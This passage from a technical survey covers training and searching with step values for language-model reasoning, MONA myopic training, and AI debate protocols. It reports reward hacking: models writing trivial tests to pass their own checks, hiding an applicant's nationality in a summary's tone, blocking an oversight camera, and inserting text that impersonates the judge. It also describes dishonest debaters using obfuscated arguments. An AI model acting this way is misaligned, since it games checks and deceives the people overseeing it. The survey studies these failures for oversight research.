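If the policy never succeeds, every value is zero and so is every advantage. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies this case with a puzzle in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. On networks with ten branches of length ten, the model never found the path, even when trained with outcome reward, VinePPO or progress rewards.

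Prakash and Buvanesh then tried provers based on models that could solve 65% and 85% of these puzzles. These provers gave non-zero advantages for about 50% and 60% of steps, but the policy still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the policy. They had to write their own implementation, so the failure is weaker evidence against PAVs than a failure with the original code would be.

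Adding easier puzzles to the training data solved the problem with outcome reward alone, if the puzzles exercised the right skill. Networks with five branches of length five worked, but networks with only two branches taught the model to try two branches and then guess. Singh and colleagues also got better results from choosing the training problems than from step credit. When they trained on problems the policy had a roughly even chance of solving, accuracy at equal tokens rose by 0.8 points on one model and 1.7 on another. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) addresses the narrowing of routes directly, with a tree search that rewards differences between sibling branches. It reports that this lets the policy solve more problems when given several attempts.

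### Oversight that doesn't depend on outcomes

Step values depend on outcomes, which does little harm in mathematics if the answer key is reliable and only the answers matter. It is a bigger problem if a developer wants step rewards as a second check on the reasoning, because step values come from the same outcome check. If a policy can pass that check when it shouldn't, a step that helps it do so has a high value.

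*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, proposes a way to train without this dependence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Under MONA, each step gets credit only for its own immediate reward, so the policy has no incentive to set up a later trick. To keep the policy from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds approval for steps that look useful for the future. The overseer must predict this usefulness without observing what the step led to. Farquhar and colleagues list *Math-Shepherd* among the methods this rule excludes.

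In one MONA experiment, a language model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code, which earns a reward for passing those tests. A separate reward depends on whether the tests are correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. Training with MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the later score. The resulting model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

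In another experiment that bears directly on rollouts, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to lend. Nationality perfectly predicts the correct decision in the invented data, so a model that hints at it in the summary scores higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. MONA did not, as long as the approval came from a language model that rated the summary.

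Farquhar and colleagues then replaced that rating with a rollout. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. This is a step value with a fixed completer. The hidden signal returned because a summary with the right tone helped the frozen model decide correctly. Using a separate model for the rollouts had removed the policy's incentive to cooperate with its future self, but not its incentive to cooperate with the completer.

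The MONA paper places ways of producing approval on a scale. At the safe end, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer's own plan. Next, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent. Further along, approval comes from simulated outcomes, and at the far end the overseer observes the real final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Of the two terms in a PAV, Q is itself outcome reward. The prover term credits only the immediate step, as MONA does, but it belongs near the far end because its approval comes from outcomes.

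MONA trains a policy on its overseer's approval, so the policy avoids good routes that the overseer doesn't understand, much as a policy trained on step values avoids valid routes that it can't yet finish. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder and which MONA would probably never have taught. MONA also doesn't address deception within a single step, and it leaves the policy an incentive to persuade the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues meant it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

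Building a good enough overseer may be the harder part. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses one of the original test environments, a small grid world where an agent can block a camera and collect its reward twice. In the original data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of runs, while those trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. With the best overseer model Heath trained, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Much of that gap may come from too little training, since Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original.

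## Searching with step values

Step values can also improve a policy's answers without any training of the policy, by guiding a search while the policy writes.

### How the search works

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, describe the most common version, beam search:

1. The search holds K partial solutions.
2. The policy writes M possible next steps for each, which gives K × M longer prefixes.
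3. A PRM scores every prefix.
4. The search keeps the K prefixes with the highest scores and repeats from step 2 until the solutions are finished.

When K and M are both 8, as in their experiments, each round cuts 64 prefixes to 8. These may all descend from the same early step, so diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) splits the budget among several separate beams. Other tree searches can also return to an earlier prefix and try again.

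Step value is the right guide to a policy's next step in search, as it is in training, if the same policy completed the rollouts behind the scores and will write the rest of the solution by plain sampling. Suppose the policy proposes four next steps with values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Choosing among them at random leads to a right answer 40% of the time, and choosing the one with the highest value leads to a right answer 60% of the time.

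More precise step values should make the search more accurate. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, using LLemma-7B to generate both the training data and the test solutions. The value of a prefix equals the average value after the policy's next step, so they combined the rollouts from each step with those from the step after it. This reduces noise without adding bias or needing more rollouts. Beam search accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the verifier's base model.

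### Scores from another model's rollouts

Developers often search with a PRM that someone else trained on rollouts from a different model. Suppose a search can keep only one of two prefixes, and their values depend on which model completes them, as follows.

| Prefix | Value under a weak completer | Value under a strong completer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Flawed | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A PRM that has learned the weak completer's values perfectly keeps the flawed prefix. This is the better choice if the weak model is searching, since it will succeed 40% of the time instead of 15%. But a strong model searching with the same PRM will succeed 50% of the time instead of 90%. The weak model also does worse if it searches with the strong completer's scores, because it keeps the valid prefix and succeeds 15% of the time instead of 40%.

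Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide a PRM's error into two parts:

score − V_search = (score − V_label) + (V_label − V_search)

V_label is the step value under the model that wrote the training rollouts, and V_search is the value under the model doing the search. Better training can shrink the first part but not the second. When the weak model searches with the strong model's scores, the second part is 0.75 for the valid prefix and 0.10 for the flawed one. Qiao and colleagues found overestimates of this kind when they compared a PRM's scores with the success rates of a weaker 2-billion-parameter model. To correct them, they train several scoring heads and give more weight to the lower scores. This makes the scores more conservative, but it uses no information about the searching policy, so it can't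 identify which prefixes that policy would have trouble finishing.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested seven open PRMs with policies they were not trained for. When Llama-3.1-8B searched on MATH-500 with the Skywork and Qwen PRMs, its accuracy kept rising as the budget grew. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, search did worse than a majority vote, which uses no PRM, and usually worse than best-of-N. A bad score in best-of-N can only lead to the wrong finished solution being picked, but in search it also determines what the policy writes next.

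It is unclear how much of this comes from the change of policy, because the PRMs also differ in their base models and training data. Liu and colleagues found that PRMs better at locating errors generally led to better answers, so this could also contribute. A cleaner test would be to train two PRMs from the same base model, each on rollouts from a different completer, and then let each completer search with both PRMs.

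The benefit of search also depended on the size of the policy. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, search did better than best-of-N with the small models but worse with the large ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models don't need help with each step. Another possible reason is that a strong model's step values barely differ, so the search mostly follows noise. Gadetsky and colleagues also found that DVTS, guided by a PRM they had trained without labels, made larger policies less accurate.

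Park and colleagues tested several policies with the same PRM, which was trained on data from Qwen models. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent. The last two policies are reasoning models.

| Policy | One solution | Best-of-64 | Beam search (K = M = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 70.2 |
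| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |

Beam search beat best-of-64 for the ordinary models but not for the reasoning models. When the search adjusted how many next steps to propose, it used about 40% as many generations for the reasoning models, and their accuracy rose to 85.4% and 87.4%. So the PRM's choices probably hurt accuracy in the full search. The PRM may have inaccurately scored long solutions in which a model tries ideas and drops them.

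### Fitting the scores to a policy

A developer can retrain a PRM for the policy that will use it. Park and colleagues had each of six policies solve 500 MATH training problems and ran rollouts from every prefix. For each policy, they then retrained the PRM's output layer to predict that policy's success rate. The new layer predicts a middle estimate and a range, and the true rate should exceed the range's lower bound nine times out of ten.

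They grouped similar predictions and measured the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, retraining cut the gap from 0.28 to 0.09. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which closely resembles the models used to produce the PRM's training data, the gap started at only 0.10 and barely changed. On problems from the AIME, a hard American competition, the gap for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 0.51 to 0.07. The AIME results need caution because a PRM that predicts near-certain failure everywhere will look well calibrated if the policy solves few of the problems.

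Calibrated scores are useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each solution is right with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one right answer is:

n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

The rule gives 7 solutions when p is 0.5 and 90 when p is 0.05. With the original scores, which were far too optimistic, it sampled about one solution per problem, and Llama-3.2-1B got 22.8% right on MATH-500. With the retrained scores, the model got 46.2% right using 64% as many samples as always sampling 64 solutions, which got 47.6% right.

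Search needs only the order of the scores. Park and colleagues point out that it doesn't need calibration, because any increasing function of the true success probability gives the same order. But no increasing function can turn 0.15 and 0.40 into 0.90 and 0.50, so simple rescaling can't correct the reversed order of the two prefixes. Retraining on the new policy's rollouts could correct it, but Park and colleagues still used the original PRM to rank solutions in their best-of-N experiments, so the results don't show whether retraining improves the ranking.

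Fitting a PRM to a weak policy can also make the PRM worse at distinguishing valid prefixes from flawed ones. If a PRM scores the valid prefix 0.90 and the flawed one 0.50, calibrating it perfectly to the weak policy changes the scores to 0.15 and 0.40, so the flawed prefix now scores higher.

### When a wider search does worse

The highest of many scores tends to be an overestimate. Suppose every candidate has a true value of 0.30, and the PRM's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of 8 scores will average about 0.44, and the highest of 64 about 0.53. If the true values differ, a wider search is more likely to include a poor candidate that, by chance, scores higher than the best candidate.

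*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with sampling separate solutions on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution had the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage beam search gained or lost over sampling on MATH, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the policy. The scorer was either a value model trained on final outcomes or a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

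| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Coverage favours separate sampling, because variety raises it and it doesn't require picking the right answer out of the 32. Counting finished solutions favours beam search, which used much more computation because it proposed eight steps for every one it kept. Even so, beam search did much worse than separate sampling at 32 solutions.

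Yu and colleagues traced 77–80% of the value model's failures on MATH to selection, meaning that the search had at least one "valid" path at some point but discarded all of them. They counted a path as valid if it had a hard label of 1 from 16 rollouts, so some of the discarded paths may have contained errors.

Long solutions may make the problem worse. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that a PRM's risk of error grows with the length of the reasoning.

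### Learning which scores to trust

A search could rely less on doubtful scores if it knew which they were. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduces BetaPRM, which predicts a step value μ and a concentration κ, a measure of confidence in that value. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible step value is. Its standard deviation is:

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

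If μ is 0.40, then σ is 0.22 when κ is 4 and 0.05 when κ is 99.

Ordinary soft-label training treats 12 successes in 16 rollouts as a target of exactly 0.75, although another 16 rollouts might give 10 successes. BetaPRM learns from the count instead. Its training assumes that the step's true success probability is drawn from the predicted Beta distribution and that each of the 16 rollouts succeeds with that probability. The more likely the observed count is under these assumptions, the lower the loss. For 12 successes, a very confident prediction of 0.75 gives the count a probability of about 0.23, a very confident prediction of 0.50 gives it 0.03, and a prediction that treats all values as equally plausible gives it 0.06. Confidence therefore lowers the loss only when the predicted value is close to the observed success rate.

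On visual mathematics problems, BetaPRM raised best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard PRM, depending on the base model. Part of this gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps. Another method used the confidence estimates to stop early when one solution was clearly ahead, and otherwise to generate new continuations from doubtful prefixes. It was slightly more accurate than best-of-16 and used 17–34% fewer tokens.

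BetaPRM estimates step value more precisely than the standard PRM, but step value doesn't measure validity, and BetaPRM was no better at finding errors. On a benchmark with human step labels, its F1 ranged from 0.6 points below the standard PRM's to 1.2 points above it across four base models.

Confidence about one completer's values also doesn't transfer to another completer. Qiao and colleagues found that, even without a deliberate change of policy, BetaPRM's average calibration error was slightly higher than a standard PRM's (0.286 against 0.257), although BetaPRM chose slightly better solutions.

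### Going back

Beam search can't return to a prefix it has dropped. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study a search that can. Unlike beam search, it aims to sample correct solutions in the same proportions as the policy would write them. This is easy with exact step values, because the search can choose each next step with a probability proportional to the policy's probability for that step multiplied by the value after it.

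Small errors in the values can add up over a long solution. In one example, a policy writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it has no c. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. The search then chooses the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters it produces about 240 extra a's, nearly five standard deviations above the expected count.

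Their algorithm, VGB, corrects such errors by sometimes deleting the last step. At each move it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it goes back or forward at random, using these weights:

- going back has a weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix;
- each possible next step has a weight equal to its probability under the policy times the estimated value after it.

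If the estimates agree, the search is equally likely to go back or forward. If the current prefix has a score of 0.40 but the scores after its next steps average 0.10, the search goes back 80% of the time. Later scores can therefore correct an earlier score that was too high.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB gets as close as desired to the target proportions if it can check final answers exactly and every estimate is within a fixed factor of the policy's true value. The work, including restarts, grows roughly with the cube of the solution's length. Exact checking is rarely possible for a mathematics problem whose answer nobody knows, and their guarantee without it is weaker. Using another model's values can also make the search very slow. A score of 0.15 for a prefix whose true value is 0.90 is wrong by a factor of 6, and the bound on the number of moves grows with the fourth power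 of that factor, or about 1,300 in this case. Their tests used small tasks, such as completing strings of brackets and writing test cases for a Python function. VGB usually matched the target proportions better than a search that never goes back, but mostly needed more computation.

If the aim is to get as many right answers as possible, backtracking creates another mismatch. A step value measures how often the model succeeds when it writes straight through to the end, but a search that can retry steps succeeds more often. Suppose the valid prefix has a value of 0.15 because five steps remain and the model gets each right 68% of the time, while the flawed prefix has a value of 0.40 because the model needs only one lucky step. If a search using the same model can recognise a failed step and try each step up to four times, it will succeed 95% of the time from the valid prefix and 87% from the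 flawed one, reversing the order of the step values.

If the search can also go back past the flaw, the choice between the two prefixes hardly matters. To get values that fit such a search, a developer would have to use the whole search as the completer, so every rollout would be a search. VGB avoids this mismatch between values and search because its target depends only on what the plain policy would write.

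### A selected solution is not a checked one

If a verifier's scores are step values, they don't measure whether the steps are correct. A developer may still present the result of a search that uses these scores as reasoning that the verifier has approved step by step.

In the train ticket problem, the false rule about percentages had a value of 0.95 and the true first step had 0.75. Suppose the policy uses the false rule in 5% of the first steps it proposes, and no other first step has a higher value. A search that keeps only the highest-valued prefix will choose the false rule whenever it is proposed, which happens 34% of the time with 8 proposals and 96% with 64. Although the values are accurate, the search with 64 proposals gets more right answers but uses wrong reasoning more often.

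Sampling in proportion to value doesn't solve this. If the weak model writes the valid and the flawed prefix equally often, 73% of its right answers will come from the flawed one, and a perfect run of VGB would reproduce that share. A value network can guide formal proof search without this risk because a program checks every step of the finished proof, a check that solutions in ordinary language lack.

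*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to estimate whether a new step is correct and another, trained on rollouts, to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. The policy proposes one step at a time, and the search accepts it with a probability equal to the product of the two scores, raised to a power that sets how strongly the scores guide the search. After five rejections, the search chooses among the rejected steps, favouring those with higher scores. The method generates several solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the answer.

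Suppose the correctness scores are 0.95 for the valid prefix and 0.10 for the flawed one. Even with the weak completer's values, the products are 0.14 and 0.04, so the search is more likely to accept the valid step. Fadeeva and colleagues included the rollout score because a model can keep restating the problem correctly without making progress. Their method was more accurate on average than beam search and voting across five benchmarks.

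In their derivation, the second score is the expected correctness of the remaining reasoning, but in practice they train it on whether rollouts reach the right answer. A wrong step can therefore still get credit if the rollout repairs the error or reaches the answer by luck. The vote also selects only an answer, so a developer who wants to show the reasoning must still choose one of the solutions that reached it. The correctness score suits that choice better than the step value does.

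## Scoring speeches in debate by who wins

Rollout labels need a reference answer, and for many questions nobody has one. Even an expert may be unable to judge directly whether a research plan is sound or a large code change is safe. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 to train models on such questions. Two models argue about an answer, a judge who may know less than either of them decides who won, and the winner gets the reward. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. The hope is that each debater will point out flaws in its opponent's case that the judge can recognise but would not have found alone.

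When a debate has several turns, a developer again has to decide how much credit each turn deserves. The usual method has the same structure as rollout labeling. A speech, or a subclaim within it, takes the place of a step, the rest of the debate is the rollout, and the judge's verdict replaces the check against a reference answer. The value of a speech is then its speaker's chance of winning from that point. This comparison is an interpretation, since the researchers who design and train debaters don't describe their work this way. The same two errors can occur, because a speaker can lose after a sound speech by defending it badly later, or win despite a flawed one.

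Debate also differs from a mathematics rollout in two ways. An opponent is trying to make the speech fail, and the judge, unlike an answer key, makes mistakes. A rough formula shows how both affect the result. Suppose the opponent always objects to a speech. If the speech is flawed, the opponent finds the flaw with probability f, and the judge accepts this real objection with probability j. Otherwise the opponent makes a false objection, which the judge accepts with probability s. The speaker wins if the judge rejects the objection:

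P(win | sound speech) = 1 − s

P(win | flawed speech) = 1 − f × j − (1 − f) × s

Let f be the probability that the opponent finds the flaw in a flawed speech; otherwise, the opponent raises a false objection. The judge accepts real objections with probability j and false ones with probability s, and a speech loses if the objection is accepted. The win rate of sound speeches then exceeds that of flawed ones by f × (j − s). With invented values of f = 0.8, j = 0.9 and s = 0.2, sound speeches win 80% of the time and flawed ones 24%. Winning is therefore evidence of soundness only if the opponent can find flaws and the judge accepts real objections more often than false ones. A more capable opponent widens the gap if it finds more flaws, but narrows it if it makes false objections more convincing.

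Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found similar conditions by experiment. Debate improved the reward labels when the critic was better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge could use the critic's argument. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

### Rewarding a speech by the judge's final confidence

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used rollouts to score speeches. The debates were over questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech, then a second speech that could respond to the opponent. The judge saw the speeches, including any quotations from the story, and gave its confidence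 in each side. Both debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts.

The reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. Arnesen and colleagues estimated it as follows:

1. One debater wrote two versions of its opening speech, and the opponent wrote one.
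2. The debate split into two branches, one for each version.
3. In each branch, the same debater wrote two versions of its second speech, which made four complete debates.
4. The judge read all four. Each second speech got the judge's confidence from its own debate, and each opening speech got the average of its two debates.

Suppose the judge's final confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that begin with opening A, and 0.7 and 0.3 in the two that begin with opening B. Averaging gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.5. But the 0.3 may be due to a poor second speech, in which case opening B loses credit for a later mistake. Two rollouts per opening are too few to tell whether this happened.

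The researchers then trained the debaters with a modified form of DPO, a method that compares two texts and makes the preferred one more likely. Standard DPO uses only which text was preferred. Theirs also used the size of the difference in scores, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer A:

target = σ(7 × (score of A − score of B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target of 0.80.

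After this training, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often than when judging the same model before DPO. The researchers also trained a "consultant", which argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training made the consultant more persuasive too, but it did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant seems to have quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters' methods worked almost equally well on a different judge, which suggests the debaters had not merely learned the first judge's quirks.

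The opponent's ability to find flaws seems to have mattered little here. Verdicts were just as accurate when debates had only one turn and neither side could reply to the other. The judge was 77% accurate with debate, 75% with speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 68% with a single consultant. So most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both sides.

The gain in accuracy means that training helped the right side more than the wrong side on average. It does not show that the reward picked out sound speeches, because half of the speeches defended a wrong answer, and training rewarded those too whenever they raised the judge's confidence.

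### Flaws that nobody can find

The formula assumes that a capable opponent can find any flaw in an argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report that in debates they ran between people, a dishonest debater could often prevent this by using what they called an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which part of the argument is at fault.

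Their simplest example is about prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two different primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent knows that the number isn't prime, because fast tests can establish this without finding a factor. But to say which claim is false, the opponent would have to find the factor, which may be beyond any computer.

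The opponent can only guess which range contains the factor, and the first debater then splits that range into ten more. After three rounds there are 1,000 possible pieces, so the opponent reaches the one with the factor in only 1 of 1,000 debates. Otherwise, the judge finds nothing wrong and the false argument wins. Even repeating the debate 100 times would expose the false argument only about 10% of the time. For a number that is hard to factor, the judge could check only far smaller pieces, so the chance would be much lower. In the formula, f is close to zero, so the gap almost disappears even if the judge is perfect.

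A flawed step in a mathematics rollout usually gets credit because the completer repairs or ignores the error, whereas a false claim in a debate gets credit because the opponent can't find it.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, since an honest debater could explain that proving a primality test correct is much easier than factoring. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to tell these from honest arguments. To build one, a debater adds a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the case for a wrong answer contains several false claims, but the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

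The same difficulty can make a sound claim lose. An honest argument may also have many steps that all have to be right. A dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere without being able to say where. To the judge, this looks the same as an honest opponent's response to an obfuscated argument. One partly written honest argument in the physics debates already had about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. If the judge's doubts about 30 claims are independent, 99% confidence in each gives only 74% confidence in the conclusion, and 98% gives only 55%.

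Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in a claim but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's confidence may rest on experience with many similar cases. Such an expert loses the debate even when the claim is true, just as a policy can fail to finish from a valid step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw. This is possible if the argument is short enough, or if it would take many errors to overturn it.

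### Betting on probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's task so that it no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, answers a question and argues for the answer. The other, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover gets a small initial reward that depends on how well the two agree.
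2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It also divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the current claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference; if it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
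5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes. In the last round, human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

For example, the estimator might assign a claim a probability of 90%, then assign the subclaims probabilities that imply the claim is only 60% likely. A prover that had output "too high" gains 0.3 times the stake for that round.

The estimator can defeat the argument about prime numbers without locating the factor. It can assign a probability of zero to the number being prime and 90% to each of the ten ranges containing no factor. These probabilities are consistent if it also treats it as certain that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. If the prover picks a range and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing.

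Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate with d rounds. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can always earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does, provided that it can answer all its own subclaims and that its argument is stable. The number ρ (rho) measures stability. *Soundness* means that for every prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computation, that limits the prover's average reward to slightly more than:

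P(prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1)

Wrong answers therefore reduce the prover's reward, and this holds even if its arguments are unstable.

### What stability costs

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its subclaims can cause only a limited doubt about its conclusion. Suppose the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε. These changes may be linked in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε:

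P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

This definition comes from the July 2026 version of the paper. An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition limits the change in each subclaim's own probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose that 400 of 600 studies do. About 100 of those 400 must be wrong before the majority disappears. If a random 100 are wrong, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being among them, and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 1 / 0.25, or 4. In a ten-step proof, one wrong step always makes the conclusion fail. If that step is random, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1 / 0.1, or 10.

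A dishonest estimator can exploit this against a sound ten-step proof. It says that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is 90% likely to be right. The prover knows that all ten are right, but whichever step it picks, the estimator is off by only 0.1, even though it has denied the whole proof. An honest estimator would give the same probabilities against the false argument about prime numbers, and the protocol can't distinguish the two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to reject both arguments, because rejecting a sound proof is a safer mistake than accepting a false one.

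The protocol therefore addresses half of the problem. It removes the credit that a flawed argument gets because nobody can find its flaw, but it doesn't help a sound argument that depends on every one of its many steps, as most mathematical proofs do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that rest on a large body of evidence.

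A developer can accept more fragile arguments by setting ρ higher, but the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. With five rounds (d = 5), ρ^d is 1,024 when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this drawback is hard to avoid. Their protocol handles the same class of problems more simply. The prover states which subclaims are true, and the opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If it is too sensitive, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the conclusion about the drug is false, at least a quarter of the supposedly supporting studies must be wrong or misreported, so picking one at random finds a bad study at least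 a quarter of the time.

This protocol catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each debate. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. But Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that if even the best way of dividing up a claim has sensitivity ρ in each round, any protocol that can only ask the judge questions and read the answers needs a number of questions that grows as ρ^d. So fragile arguments will take many questions to check in any debate format that has no other kind of access to human judgement.

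Despite these results, the new protocols may not solve the original problem. Barnes and Christiano wanted to distinguish honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both does not do that. Critics of the first version of prover-estimator debate raised this objection publicly and did not think the protocol should change people's views very much. It is also unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

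Training may also fail to produce a good estimator. The soundness proof shows that one exists, but constructs it with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it needs the true answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover with reinforcement learning and an estimator with supervised learning, on questions about long texts. The models settled into uninformative behaviour or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can learn. Their evidence is weak, because both debaters started from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, and because they trained the estimator to match a larger model's labels, whereas the theorem requires an estimator that responds to the prover's strategy.

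### Debate as a training reward

The strongest evidence that debate helps in training comes from a simpler format. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote solutions as the generator and argued against them as the critic. The judge voted eight times. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

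At its best point in training, the model solved 74.7% of new problems with debate, 72.6% when the judge read the solution without a critique, and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The two-point difference between debate and judging without a critique comes from only four runs of the first and three of the second, and the reported statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

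More importantly, later in training without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps it near the peak is much more useful than one that lets it fall afterward.

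However, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. A solution with a false step but a correct answer, like the one with "2 days in a day", should therefore win, and a critic who correctly points out the false step should lose. This also makes judging harder, because once the critic has found a flaw, the judge can no longer trust the solution and may have to work out the answer alone. The experiment shows that debate can protect a final-answer reward from manipulation, but it doesn't test whether debate rewards valid steps.

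Like Arnesen and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues used rollouts to credit early turns. For each training problem, they picked one turn at random and generated everything before it once. They then sampled several responses at that turn, continued each to a verdict with the current model, and trained only on the chosen turn. The eight votes averaged out the judge's inconsistency, but each response got only one continuation, so its score still depended on whether it happened to meet a good or a bad critique.

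In a longer version, the generator also replied to the critique before the judge decided. The original solution's credit then depended partly on this reply, so a correct solution could lose because of a poor defence. The reply did not help with the standard judge, but it did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to 50 words. In that setting, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the generator could use its reply to correct them.

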